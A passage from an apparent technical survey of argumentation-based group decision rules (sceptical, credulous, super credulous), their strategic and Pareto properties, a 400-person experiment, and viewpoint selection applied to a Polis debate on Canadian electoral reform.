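in(L) ∩ out(M) = ∅ and out(L) ∩ in(M) = ∅.

The label "undecided" conflicts with no other label, so a labelling that leaves every argument undecided is compatible with every other labelling. Compatibility is therefore not transitive. If a and b attack each other, someone who accepts a and someone who accepts b are both compatible with someone who leaves both arguments undecided, but not with each other.

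Under a stricter relation, L is *less or equally committed* than M, written L ⊑ M, if in(L) ⊆ in(M) and out(L) ⊆ out(M). Anyone who holds M then agrees with everything that L accepts or rejects.

A committee could always satisfy both requirements by leaving every argument undecided. Caminada and Pigozzi therefore propose three rules, each of which decides as much as its own standard of agreement allows. Under all three, the result depends only on which labellings the members hold, not on how many members hold each one, so one dissenter has the same effect as fifty with the same labelling.

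### The sceptical rule

Caminada and Pigozzi describe the *sceptical rule* as a meeting in which the chair goes through the arguments one by one. The group provisionally accepts an argument if all members accept it and provisionally rejects it if all members reject it. Every other argument is undecided.

The chair then checks whether the group can justify these labels. An argument labelled "in" becomes undecided unless all its attackers are out, and one labelled "out" becomes undecided unless at least one of its attackers is in. Each change can remove the justification for another label, so the chair repeats the check until nothing changes.

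This check would be unnecessary in classical logic. If each member's beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them, then the beliefs they all share have the same two properties. But in an argumentation framework, members can agree on a label for different reasons, and their shared position may not include those reasons. Suppose a and b attack each other, and both attack c. One member accepts a and the other accepts b.

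| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | in | out | out |
| Member 2 | out | in | out |
| After the vote | undecided | undecided | out |
| After the check | undecided | undecided | undecided |

Both members reject c, but the group leaves it undecided because the group accepts neither of c's attackers. If c attacked a fourth argument d, both members would accept d, but the group would leave d undecided too. Caminada and Pigozzi relate this to Horty's doubts about floating conclusions. If one adviser trusted the brother's letter and another trusted the sister's, both would tell the man to pay for the yacht, but that advice would not follow from the sceptical rule.

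The check produces what Caminada and Pigozzi call the *down-admissible labelling* of the provisional labelling L, which is the most committed admissible labelling that is less or equally committed than L. There is only one, because any two admissible labellings that are less or equally committed than L can be merged. They cannot contradict each other, since every "in" or "out" in either of them comes from L, and the merged labelling is admissible because each label keeps its justification. Merging all such labellings gives the most committed one. The chair can remove unjustified labels in any order and reach the same result, because an unjustified label cannot become justified when other arguments become undecided.

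This result holds for labellings but not for sets of arguments. If a and b attack each other, the set {a, b} has two largest admissible subsets, {a} and {b}. But if both start labelled "in", the check makes both undecided, because keeping a "in" would require b to be "out", and the check never changes "in" to "out".

If every member submits a complete labelling, the sceptical outcome is also complete. Suppose it left an argument x undecided although all of x's attackers were out. Every member would also reject those attackers and so accept x. The group could then have accepted x too, which contradicts the outcome being as committed as possible. The same reasoning shows that x can't be left undecided if one of its attackers is in.

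### The credulous and super credulous rules

Now suppose, on the same graph, member 1 accepts argument a while member 2 is undecided about everything. Under the sceptical rule, the group is undecided about every argument. The *credulous rule* lets the group accept an argument if at least one member accepts it and nobody rejects it, and reject an argument if at least one member rejects it and nobody accepts it. The chair then makes the same check as before.

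| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | in | out | out |
| Member 2 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Sceptical outcome | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Credulous outcome | in | out | out |

The credulous verdict is compatible with both members' labellings, but member 2 may still find it hard to defend. If he abstained because he had not studied the case, he can rely on his colleague, but if he studied it and concluded that the evidence favours neither side, he thinks the group is wrong to accept a. Under compatibility, both kinds of abstention count as no objection.

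When the members disagree about a and b, as in the earlier example, the credulous rule leaves as many arguments undecided as the sceptical one. Each has a supporter and an opponent, so both a and b become undecided, and so does c.

A credulous outcome is always admissible but need not be complete. Caminada and Pigozzi show this by adding one argument to the contract case. Suppose one judge has examined only the contract and found it valid, while another has examined only the defendant's conduct and found a breach.

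| | a (liable) | b (no contract) | b′ (contract) | c (no breach) | c′ (breach) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | undecided | out | in | undecided | undecided |
| Judge 2 | undecided | undecided | undecided | out | in |
| Sceptical | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Credulous | undecided | out | in | out | in |
| Super credulous | in | out | in | out | in |

Under the credulous rule, the court rejects both objections to the claim but still abstains on the claim itself. The *super credulous rule* extends the credulous verdict by accepting any undecided argument whose attackers are all out and rejecting any that has an attacker in, until no such argument is left. This produces the *up-complete labelling*, the least committed complete labelling that keeps every "in" and "out" the group already had. The court now finds the defendant liable, although neither judge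 reached that conclusion alone.

The extra step never creates a conflict with a member's view. If the group newly accepts an argument, it rejects all of that argument's attackers. By compatibility, no member accepts any of those attackers, so no member can reject the argument. If the group newly rejects an argument, it accepts at least one of that argument's attackers. No member rejects that attacker, so no member can accept the argument. The same step yields the grounded labelling when applied to a labelling that leaves every argument undecided.

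Caminada and Pigozzi consider going further by letting the group adopt any largest labelling compatible with its members' views. There can be several of these. If the two judges disagreed about the contract and had no view on the breach, the court could add either "breach" or "no breach", with no reason to prefer one. Applying one of the three rules to all the largest labellings would give a single answer, but nobody's vote might support it. Suppose x and y attack each other, y also attacks itself, and every member is undecided about both. The only largest compatible labelling accepts x, so the group would accept x although no member does.

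### What the rules give up

The table compares the three rules with argument-wise plurality when all members submit complete labellings and no votes tie.

| Condition | Plurality | Sceptical | Credulous | Super credulous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is always complete | no | yes | no | yes |
| The outcome is compatible with every member's view | no | yes | yes | yes |
| An argument's label depends only on the votes on it (independence) | yes | no | no | no |
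| If all members submit the same labelling, the group adopts it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| If all members give one argument the same label, so does the group | yes | no | no | no |
| The group accepts or rejects an argument only if some member does | yes | yes | yes | no |

*Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* lists completeness among the conditions that all three rules meet, but according to the paper's appendix, the credulous rule does not always meet it.

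The sceptical and super credulous rules avoid the impossibility theorems by giving up independence. In the graph with a, b and c, two members who accept a also reject c, and so does the group. If one of them switches to b, both still reject c, but the group becomes undecided about it.

It may seem worse that a group can fail to adopt a view that all its members share. Caminada and Pigozzi discuss a court case from the economist Klaus Nehring in which a defendant owes damages if and only if he had a duty of care, was negligent and thereby caused the harm. Each of three judges denies a different condition and accepts the other two. All three therefore deny that damages are due, although a majority accepts each condition.

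We can draw this as a graph in which a claim for damages has three attackers, one for each condition that could be missing. Each attacker and its corresponding condition attack each other. Every judge rejects the claim, but the judges disagree about each attacker. All three of Caminada and Pigozzi's rules leave the whole graph undecided, including the claim.

Nehring argues that a group should respect unanimity about an outcome when its members share a personal interest in that outcome. When they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do, he thinks the reasons can matter more. If evidence about one condition has no bearing on the others, the votes on the conditions contain all the relevant information, and a court could rightly overrule its members' unanimous conclusion. The compatible rules do not overrule such a conclusion, since they abstain on the claim instead of accepting it.

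All three rules also leave every argument undecided in the original contract case with three judges and in the murder case, because every argument in those graphs has at least one supporter and one opponent. Under these rules, detective 1 never has to argue against the alibi, but the detectives have no conclusion to report.

### Whose vote counts, and what happens in large groups

Suppose Gabriella accepts every argument Martin accepts, rejects every argument he rejects, and takes a position on some where he abstains. Her presence doesn't affect the result under the sceptical rule, because the group cannot take a position where Martin abstains. Under the two credulous rules, the result would be the same without Martin, because Gabriella already holds all his positions and his abstentions block nothing.

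In a large group with many opinions, there may be little that nobody opposes. Caminada and Pigozzi work out what happens when the members together hold every permitted labelling of a given kind.

| Labellings represented in the group | Sceptical outcome | Credulous and super credulous outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| all preferred labellings | ideal | ideal |
| all complete labellings | grounded | ideal |
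| all admissible labellings | everything undecided | ideal |

"Ideal" here means the labelling that accepts the ideal extension. The first row holds because merging two compatible admissible labellings gives another admissible labelling. A preferred labelling cannot be extended to a larger admissible labelling, so merging the group's verdict with it adds nothing. The verdict is therefore part of every preferred labelling, even under the credulous rules. When the grounded labelling is among the votes, as in the second row, the sceptical rule cannot accept or reject any argument that the grounded labelling leaves undecided.

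Caminada and Pigozzi conclude from these results that their rules still give meaningful answers in large groups, but whether they do depends on the graph. In the murder case, the contract case and the choice between treatments, the ideal extension is empty, so a group whose members together held every preferred position would decide nothing.

### Would the members prefer another verdict?

Members may prefer some compatible verdicts to others. Caminada, Pigozzi and Podlaszewski, in *Manipulation in Group Argument Evaluation*, assume that each member most wants the group to adopt his own labelling and ranks the others by how much they differ from it. One way to compare two verdicts is by sets: a member prefers the first if the arguments on which it differs from his labelling are a proper subset of those on which the second does. The other is by number: he prefers the verdict that differs on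 fewer arguments.

A verdict is *Pareto optimal* if no alternative is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. Awad, Caminada and colleagues (2016), in *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)*, test the three rules with eight measures of difference. Some measures count groups of arguments that are in sync instead of single arguments. Some place "undecided" midway between "in" and "out", so for a member who accepts an argument, a group verdict of "out" is worse than "undecided".

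The sceptical rule is Pareto optimal under all eight measures, even if members use different ones. But the proof compares its outcome only with admissible labellings that are less or equally committed than every member's view. The sceptical outcome is the most committed of these, so none of the others can be closer to any member's view.

Members may prefer a different outcome to the sceptical one if the comparison includes outcomes that compatibility rules out. In the example where member 1 accepts a, member 2 accepts b, and both reject c, the sceptical outcome differs from each member's view on all three arguments. If the committee adopted member 2's labelling instead, member 2 would agree with it fully and member 1 would disagree on only two arguments. Both members therefore prefer this labelling to the sceptical outcome if all differences between labels count equally. Compatibility excludes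 it because member 1 would have to defend b.

The comparison covers all compatible admissible labellings for the credulous rule and all compatible complete labellings for the super credulous rule. Both rules are Pareto optimal when members compare verdicts by the set of arguments on which each differs from their own view, but not when they compare them by the number of such arguments. In one example from Caminada and colleagues, the credulous outcome differs from each of two members' views on five arguments, while another compatible labelling differs from each on only four.

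The two judges who each examined half of the contract case give a simpler example for the super credulous rule. The finding of liability differs from each judge's view on three arguments, whereas leaving everything undecided differs on only two, so by this measure both judges would prefer no verdict. That seems a reason to doubt the measure as much as the rule. Judge 1 has no opinion about the breach, and if he trusts his colleague's findings, he should welcome them. Counting differences treats them as a disagreement.

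### Lies that help and lies that harm

In the same examples, a member can sometimes bring the group's verdict closer to his own view by misreporting that view. Suppose member 1, who accepts a, knows that member 2 accepts b and that the sceptical rule will leave everything undecided. If he pretends to accept b, the votes agree, and the group accepts b and rejects a and c. He then disagrees with the group on two arguments instead of three. Member 2 gains more, because the group adopts her whole view.

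Caminada and colleagues call this a *benevolent lie*, one that benefits the liar and at least one other member and harms nobody. Awad and colleagues prove that under the sceptical rule, every profitable lie is benevolent for all the measures they consider. Whatever the liar submits, the outcome is at most as committed as every honest member's view. Each newly decided argument therefore moves the outcome closer to every honest member's view, but may move it closer to or further from the liar's. Each argument that becomes undecided moves the outcome no further from the honest members' views than from the liar's. So if the liar gains overall, every honest member gains at least as much.

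This does not contradict the result about Pareto optimality, because the lie produces a verdict incompatible with the liar's real view. Member 1 gets the group to reject c, but he then has to defend b in public. The rule protects members only from defending what they voted against, so a member who lies may have to defend something he disbelieves.

Whether a member gains by lying depends on how he regards abstention. If "undecided" is midway between "in" and "out", the lie leads to a verdict four units from member 1's own view, two for each of two arguments, while the honest verdict is only three units away. If a and b attacked three arguments instead of one, the honest verdict would be five units away, and he would again gain by lying.

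Under one kind of preference, the sceptical rule gives a member no incentive to lie. He must compare verdicts by sets and keep direct contradictions separate from disagreements that involve an abstention. An honest vote never leads to a verdict that contradicts his view, so a verdict he prefers could not contradict it either, nor could it decide anything on which he abstains. That verdict would therefore be less or equally committed than his own view and everyone else's. The honest outcome is already the most committed verdict that meets this condition, so lying cannot improve on it.

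Under the two credulous rules, lies can harm other members. Suppose again that member 1 accepts a and member 2 is undecided about everything. If both vote honestly, the group accepts a. If member 2 pretends to accept b, every argument becomes undecided, as he wants, and member 1 loses the verdict that matched his view. These rules give abstainers a particular reason to lie, because they can stop the group from accepting an argument only by falsely objecting to it.

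### Between one dissenter and a majority

In *Interval Methods for Judgment Aggregation in Argumentation*, Booth, Awad and Rahwan (2014) describe a family of rules that includes letting one dissenter block a label, letting a majority decide, and many options in between. The committee chooses a set Y of pairs of numbers (k, l) with k < l. It accepts an argument if l members accept it, k reject it, and (k, l) belongs to Y. It rejects the argument if l members reject it, k accept it, and (k, l) belongs to Y. Otherwise it labels the argument undecided.

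| Rule for the vote | Pairs (k opposed, l in favour) in Y |
|---|---|
| sceptical | only (0, n) |
| credulous | all (0, l) with l at least 1 |
| strict majority | all with l > n/2 |
| plurality, with ties undecided | all with l > k and l > n − k − l |

A committee of ten could also require, for example, at least eight votes in favour and at most one against. This rule may not produce a complete labelling, but Booth and his co-authors show that the group can repair the result by taking the down-admissible labelling and then the up-complete one. The repair gives up independence but keeps a weaker version of it, in which an argument's label depends only on the votes on that argument and on the arguments that have a path of attacks leading to it.

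When the group votes by majority, this repair can reverse its verdict. In the contract case with three judges, the majority rejects the claim but accepts neither of its attackers, so the claim's label changes from "out" to "undecided". Since both attackers are out, the group then accepts the claim and finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he is not. Majority voting with this repair gives a complete verdict where Caminada and Pigozzi's rules give none. But in Nehring's case, it makes the court award damages that all three judges would refuse, and each judge would have to defend that award.

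### An experiment with 400 people

*Experimental Assessment* describes a test of whether people share the concern behind the compatible rules. In 2015, 400 US residents each read six short stories about a committee of ten that had to decide on a main argument. In one story, the committee was considering whether the government should stock up on flu medicine:

- A: An expert virologist says that Mexican flu is a threatening pandemic, so the government should stock up.
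- B: According to some journalists, the expert has a financial interest in companies that make the medicine, so his advice is unreliable.
- C: According to his employer, he has no such interest, so his advice is reliable.

A table showed participants, for example, that six members rejected B and accepted C, while four did the opposite. Participants could then conclude that the government should stock up, which follows the majority, or that the group is undecided, which is the only verdict compatible with all ten members' views. If the group was undecided, the committee would postpone the decision or another body would take it over.

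The researchers varied three things. Each participant saw votes of either 6 to 4 or 9 to 1 throughout. Each also read one of four versions of the instructions. One was plain, one included a reminder of the consequences, one included a statement that all members would have to defend the decision, and one included a statement that all would share responsibility for a mistake. In three of the six stories, accepting A would harm a particular person, for example by banning a footballer for three matches.

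| Stories | Answers that followed the majority |
|---|---|
| all | 64% |
| with personal harm | 59% |
| without personal harm | 68% |
| votes of 6 to 4 | 58% |
| votes of 9 to 1 | 64% in the preprint, probably about 70% |

The preprint's figures for the two vote ratios, 58 and 64 per cent, do not fit its overall figure of 64 per cent. They would average 61 if the groups were about equal in size. The preprint's analysis of variance implies a gap of about 12 percentage points between the two ratios, and the same calculation correctly gives the 9-point gap for personal harm. The figure for 9 to 1 was therefore probably about 70 per cent.

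Participants significantly preferred the majority's verdict in 11 of the 16 combinations of conditions and never significantly preferred the undecided one. They were least willing to follow the majority when the vote was close and the decision would harm someone, but even then they were roughly evenly split. Personal harm and the vote ratio both had statistically significant effects.

The four versions of the instructions made no significant difference. Telling participants that members would have to defend the decision, or share the blame for it, did not make them favour a compatible verdict. This is the result most relevant to Caminada and Pigozzi, who recommend their rules because every member can defend the outcome. The study was probably large enough to detect anything more than a small effect.

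The researchers suggest an explanation based on the fact that every committee member in the stories had taken a side. An undecided verdict would have forced all ten to defend a position that none of them held. Let D be the inconvenience to a member of defending a decision they opposed, and U the inconvenience of defending indecision when they had taken a side. With m dissenters among N members, the total inconvenience is mD if the committee follows the majority and NU if it returns an undecided verdict. The majority's verdict is therefore better if U > (m/N)D. For a vote of 6 to 4, this holds if defending indecision is more than 40 per cent as unpleasant as defending the opposite view. For 9 to 1, the threshold is 10 per cent. Compatibility, by contrast, treats U as zero.

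The majority always favoured the main argument, and participants could not choose to reject it. We therefore cannot tell from the results whether they preferred majority rule, accepting the argument, or avoiding delay. The same people might have behaved differently if the majority had opposed the argument.

The evidence for an effect of personal harm comes from comparing three stories with three others that also differed in subject. A jury's view of a suspect and a company's choice of holiday destination may call for different standards of proof for reasons other than harm. The researchers also noticed afterwards that one argument in a story about school uniforms might not attack its intended target, but leaving that story out did not substantially change the results.

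The experiment also does not compare complete rules. Each committee consisted of two camps with opposite views, and the larger camp's position was always consistent. Participants never saw a case like the contract dispute, where voting on each argument produces an indefensible result. Adopting the labelling that most members submitted would have given the same answer as voting on each argument. Since nobody abstained, the sceptical, credulous and super credulous rules all gave the same answer as one another. The researchers therefore present their results as evidence about two principles, following the majority and contradicting nobody, and not about the rules themselves.

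The participants also judged the committees from outside. None had voted, and none would have to defend a conclusion they had opposed. Someone may consider that burden acceptable for a fictional committee member and still resent it on a real committee. An experiment in which people vote, lose and then have to defend the outcome would test the demand more directly.

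## A debate on Canadian electoral reform: choosing several evaluations at once

The organisers of a public consultation can report several positions, whereas a committee has to agree on one verdict. On the online platform Polis, participants post short comments and vote on one another's. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), Polis then sorts users into clusters by their votes and looks for comments that represent their opinions.

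Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, object that the comments chosen for a cluster may contradict one another and that the choice is generally hard to explain. They propose instead to report the few preferred extensions, which they call viewpoints, that together best represent the participants.

### Eight comments and 187 ballots

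Their example comes from a Polis conversation about electoral reform in Canada, where the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its seat (first past the post). They picked eight comments, which are paraphrased here. The single transferable vote (STV) lets people rank candidates, and the mixed-member proportional system (MMP) adds party seats to the district seats.

| Comment | In favour of | Content |
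|---|---|---|
| f1 | first past the post | Proportional systems divide opinion so much that nothing gets done. |
| f2 | first past the post | It makes government more stable. |
| p1 | proportional representation | A party's share of seats should match its share of the vote. |
| p2 | proportional representation | It reduces partisanship and encourages cooperation. |
| p3 | proportional representation | It prevents wild swings in policy. |
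| s1 | STV | Unlike MMP, it does not give parties a formal role. |
| s2 | STV | Naming a favourite and some alternatives is simple. |
| m1 | MMP | It is simpler than STV, so the public is more likely to support it. |

Bernreiter and colleagues added the attacks by hand. Their graph consists of three separate disputes:

- f1 attacks p1, and f1 and p2 attack each other;
- f2 and p3 attack each other;
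- m1 conflicts with both s1 and s2.

Each dispute has two possible outcomes: f1 or {p1, p2}, f2 or p3, and m1 or {s1, s2}. The graph therefore has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 preferred extensions.

The ballots come from 187 real people who each approved at least one of the eight comments, and few of them look like evaluations of the graph. The most common ballot, cast by 33 voters, is {p1}, which is not admissible because p1 does not defend itself against f1. Another 31 voters approved {p1, p2, p3}, which is admissible. Seven approved {f2, p1, p2, p3}, although f2 and p3 attack each other. Overall, 21 ballots contain a conflict, and another 51 include p1 without p2, its only defender. Only one voter approved exactly the comments in a preferred extension.

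The rules for detectives and committees take complete labellings as input, so they cannot be applied to these ballots. A majority vote on each comment also fails, because only p1 has the approval of more than half the voters (111 of 187), and {p1} is not admissible.

### Measuring representation

Let A be the set of arguments that a voter approves. A viewpoint π represents this voter to the degree

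rep(π) = |π ∩ A| / |A|,

the share of the approved arguments that π contains. If the organisers select several viewpoints, only the one that fits the voter best counts. Two voters approved {f2, p1, p2}, and three of the eight viewpoints represent them as follows.

| Viewpoint | Approved arguments it contains | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| {f1, f2, m1} | f2 | 1/3 |
| {p1, p2, p3, m1} | p1, p2 | 2/3 |
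| {f2, p1, p2, m1} | f2, p1, p2 | 1 |

A report with only the viewpoints {f1, f2, m1} and {p1, p2, p3, m1} would represent these voters to degree 2/3.

Bernreiter and colleagues justify the measure by assuming that each voter would reach a consistent and defensible position if she had time to consider every argument. Her ballot is an incomplete and perhaps mistaken indication of that position, and rep(π) measures how well the ballot fits the hypothesis that the position is π. Because any two preferred extensions conflict, she could end up with only one of them, so the best fit counts rather than the average.

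If a viewpoint includes comments that a voter did not approve, the measure ignores them. A voter who approved only p1 therefore counts as fully represented by {p1, p2, p3, s1, s2}. She may not have seen the other four comments, or she may have voted against them. Polis lets people disagree with a comment, but the model leaves disagreement out. Bernreiter and colleagues name disapproval as a possible extension.

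### Core-representation

No viewpoint can fully represent a ballot that contains a conflict, and some conflict-free ballots cannot be fully represented either. In an example from Bernreiter and colleagues, the preferred extensions are {a, b} and {a, c}, and a voter approves a, c, d and e. Nothing can defend d or e, so her representation is at most 1/2, even though {a, c} contains every argument she approves that can be defended.

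*Core-representation* corrects for this. Let μ be the largest number of the voter's approved arguments that any single preferred extension contains. Then

repᶜ(π) = |π ∩ A| / μ,

or 1 if μ = 0. In the example μ = 2, so {a, c} represents the voter to degree 1. It is always possible to core-represent everyone perfectly, since the organisers can select a best viewpoint for each voter.

The drawback of this correction is that it can count a voter as perfectly represented by viewpoints that disagree with each other. For the seven voters who approved {f2, p1, p2, p3}, μ is 3, so a viewpoint that drops f2 and one that drops p3 both represent them perfectly, although the two disagree about whether first past the post makes government more stable. If none of the arguments a voter approves is defensible, every viewpoint counts as representing her perfectly.

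### Four rules for choosing

If the organisers want to report at most k viewpoints, they need a rule for choosing them. Bernreiter and colleagues compare four:

- *Utilitarian* maximises the voters' average representation.
- *Egalitarian* maximises the representation of the worst-represented voter.
- *Harmonic* sorts the voters from worst to best represented, multiplies their scores by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and maximises the sum.
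- *MaxCov* (maximum coverage) maximises the number of fully represented voters.

Suppose there are four voters and three viewpoints, and k = 1.

| Viewpoint | Voters' scores | Average | Lowest | Harmonic sum | Fully represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.08 | 3 |
| π₂ | 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.725 | 0.4 | 1.23 | 2 |
| π₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 0 |

Utilitarian and MaxCov choose π₁, Harmonic chooses π₂, and Egalitarian chooses π₃.

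Let P = {p1, p2, p3, s1, s2}, B = {f2, p1, p2, m1} and F = {f1, f2, m1}. With k = 2, all four rules select P from the Canadian data, which favours proportional representation. Depending on the rule, the other set selected is either B, which combines arguments from both sides, or F, which rejects every argument for proportional representation.

| Selection | Chosen by | Average | Lowest | Fully represented |
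|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and B | Utilitarian, MaxCov | 0.938 | 0 | 159 |
| P and F | Harmonic, Egalitarian | 0.936 | 0.5 | 154 |

The averages are almost equal, but different people benefit. Three voters approved only f1, which neither P nor B contains, so they have no representation under Utilitarian. Choosing F instead represents them fully, but reduces the representation of nine voters who approved f2 and p1 from 1 to 1/2. P and F also disagree on all eight comments, so they are as far apart as two viewpoints can be by the distance that Fichte and colleagues use.

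Bernreiter and colleagues stop at two viewpoints here, but a third would complete the representation. On their ballots, P, B and F together fully represent all 166 voters whose ballots contain no conflict, and perfectly core-represent all 187 voters.

### Does a large group deserve its own viewpoint?

When k viewpoints are selected to represent n voters, a group of at least n/k voters has a claim to one of them if a single viewpoint could fully represent everyone in the group. *Strong justified representation* requires that each such group has a selected viewpoint that fully represents all its members.

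This can be impossible. Suppose the preferred extensions are {a, c}, {a, d} and {a, e}. Voter 1 approves only a, and voters 2, 3 and 4 approve {a, c}, {a, d} and {a, e} respectively. With k = 2, any two voters form a large enough group. Voter 1 can therefore pair with each of the other three voters, and each pair needs a different viewpoint, so two viewpoints are not enough.

Even when the condition can be met, it can give a poor selection. With two viewpoints for the Canadian voters, the only pair that meets it is P and {p1, p2, p3, m1}, because each could fully represent more than half of the voters. Both favour proportional representation and differ only over STV and MMP. The average would fall to 0.84, and 18 voters who approved only comments for first past the post would have no representation.

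*Justified representation* is a weaker requirement, under which at least one member of every such group must be fully represented. MaxCov always satisfies it. Suppose it didn't, and some group of at least n/k voters had no fully represented member. The k selected viewpoints would then fully represent at most n − n/k voters. If we credit each of these voters to one viewpoint that fully represents them, some viewpoint gets fewer than n/k. Replacing it with the viewpoint that fully represents the neglected group would increase the number of fully represented voters, which is impossible because MaxCov already maximizes that number.

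The other three rules can violate the condition. Take four voters and three viewpoints, with k = 2:

- π₁ = {a, b, c, d}, which voters 1 and 2 both approve in full;
- π₂ = {a, b, c, e, f, g, h}, of which voter 3 approves {e, f, g, h};
- π₃ = {a, b, c, e, i, j, k}, of which voter 4 approves {e, i, j, k}.

Selecting π₂ and π₃ gives the four voters scores of 3/4, 3/4, 1 and 1. Any selection that includes π₁ gives voter 3 or voter 4 a score of 1/4 and the other voters 1. Utilitarian, Egalitarian and Harmonic all choose π₂ and π₃, so half the electorate agrees on a viewpoint that is not selected. Whether this is unfair is debatable, since both of those voters still get three quarters of what they approved.

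### Computation and simulations

Finding the best selection is hard even for one voter. If she approves a single argument, some viewpoint fully represents her exactly when that argument is credulously accepted, and deciding this is NP-complete. Deciding whether at most k viewpoints can achieve perfect core-representation is probably harder still, because one must first find μ for each voter. Bernreiter and colleagues show that, even with two voters, this problem is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, a class between NP and the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

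For a small graph, a computer can list all the preferred extensions and try every combination of k of them. For larger graphs, Bernreiter and colleagues propose greedy versions of the rules, which repeatedly add the viewpoint that improves the score most. They timed the Utilitarian rule on 30 generated graphs of each size, with about 100 voters and a limit of 45 seconds.

| Preferred extensions | Exact rule: solved | Exact rule: average seconds | Greedy rule: solved | Greedy rule: average seconds |
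|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–12 | 30 | 0.03 | 30 | 0.01 |
| 18–22 | 30 | 5.63 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 23–27 | 1 | 17.24 | 30 | 0.06 |
| 28–32 | 0 | – | 30 | 0.12 |

The greedy rule still chose 64 viewpoints out of 256 in 22 seconds, but ran out of time on 512. In the tests, Greedy Utilitarian's average score never fell below 99 per cent of the optimum, but Greedy Egalitarian fell to 74 per cent with five viewpoints.

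To compare the rules, Bernreiter and colleagues generated 2,750 artificial discussions. Each had ten preferred extensions, five of which served as the true positions of five camps of 20 voters. The ballots were noisy versions of these positions. When selecting three viewpoints, every rule beat a random selection, though random selections also did fairly well on average representation. MaxCov did badly for the worst-represented voter, and its average representation fell sharply as the noise increased. Harmonic did almost as well as Egalitarian for the worst-represented voter and stayed close to Utilitarian on the other measures. Representation was only slightly worse with three or four viewpoints than with five, and it improved little beyond five.

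They therefore recommend MaxCov if justified representation is essential. Otherwise, they recommend Utilitarian, or Harmonic for more fairness. In the simulations, each voter starts from a preferred extension and departs from it by random error. The results show how well the rules recover such positions, but not whether real participants have them.

### Selecting comments without a graph

Later work on online deliberation mostly selects single comments and does not use attacks. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies justified representation to the top comments in a ranking. If everyone in a large enough group approves of the same comment, the top comments must include one that at least one member of the group approves of.

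Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, point out that this guarantee is weak. If the organisers select seven opinions, two very popular ones may satisfy it, and the other five can be anything. The paper therefore also considers a balanced version, which assigns roughly the same number of participants to each selected opinion, and requires the opinions to differ. Two opinions count as similar if much the same people approve them. On data from Remesh, another deliberation platform, no method was best on every criterion, but the paper's method gave the best compromise between proportionality and diversity when selecting one to five opinions.

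These methods need only votes, so nobody has to decide which comments conflict. But a list of popular comments does not show which of them a person could consistently hold. A reader who sees p1, f2 and p3 at the top of a list cannot tell that f2 and p3 exclude each other on Bernreiter and colleagues' reading.

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, use links between arguments but do not compute extensions, because they hold that a machine should not decide which arguments voters stop considering. Their rule selects the arguments people see before they vote, using only public endorsements and links of rebuttal or support, and each voter can adjust the weights. In simulations, the displayed arguments covered about 0.035 less of the range of available reasons than the best possible selection.

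Their objection has some force against the Canadian report, but the preferred extensions don't cause the omission, since each of the eight comments belongs to at least one of them. Choosing only P and B removes f1, and any short summary has to leave something out.

### What the viewpoints add, and what they leave open

A preferred extension includes a position on every issue it can, so a viewpoint may contain arguments that few of its supporters approved. P includes both arguments for STV, but only 16 of the 187 voters approved either of them. If P and B exchanged their arguments about STV and MMP, the average would fall only from 0.938 to 0.932, and only four voters would be worse represented. A minister who concluded from P that supporters of proportional representation prefer STV would be relying on those four voters.

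*Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (Müller, Vesic and Yun, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Suppose Alex says that a violin is a Stradivarius, and nobody has an argument against it. Under Dung's complete and preferred semantics, we must accept the claim, but someone who suspects that Alex knows nothing about violins can reasonably decline to. If so, a person's considered position need not be a preferred extension, however long they reflect.

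Reporting several viewpoints also does not produce a decision. P and B disagree about f2 and p3 and about which proportional system is better, and Canada can adopt only one voting system. The two viewpoints also have unequal support. P alone fully represents 135 voters, and adding B raises the total by 24. Organisers who print the viewpoints side by side without these numbers could make the public seem evenly divided.

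The selection also depends on who draws the attacks, and Bernreiter and colleagues warn that a moderator's own views can influence this step. For example, a moderator could leave out the arrow from f1 to p1, since someone could think it fair for seats to match votes and still expect deadlock, as two voters apparently did. Without this arrow, p1 would have no attackers and would belong to every viewpoint, so F would become {p1, f1, f2, m1}. F and P together would then reach an average of 0.965 and fully represent 165 voters, so Utilitarian and MaxCov would no longer choose P and B.

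Software could draw the arrows instead. *Advancing Deliberative Discourse Measurement* (2025) tries out abstract argumentation on a discussion of abortion, partly to reduce manual coding. *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (2026) combines language models with fixed rules to find attacks and support in policy documents. But it argues that these two relations miss much of real policy debate, where one argument often frames an issue differently from another without rejecting it.

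The conflict between f2 and p3 may be a case of this. One comment is about stable government and the other about lasting policies, and a country could have one without the other. Of the 40 voters who approved f2, 14 also approved p3. These 14 count as inconsistent in the graph, but they may have read the comments differently from the people who drew the arrows.

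## Three agents who draw different graphs

The Canadian ballots were compared with a single graph that somebody else had drawn. Suppose instead that each agent draws their own.

Three reviewers compare three studies of the same drug. Argument A is that the first study is reliable, B that the second is, and C that the third is. One argument attacks another if its study exposes a flaw in the other's. The reviewers have read all three studies but disagree about which criticisms are sound.

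| | Attacks | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | A → B, B → C | A, C | B |
| Reviewer 2 | B → C, C → A | A, B | C |
| Reviewer 3 | C → A, A → B | B, C | A |
| Majority vote on attacks | A → B, B → C, C → A | none | none |
| Majority vote on verdicts | – | A, B, C | none |

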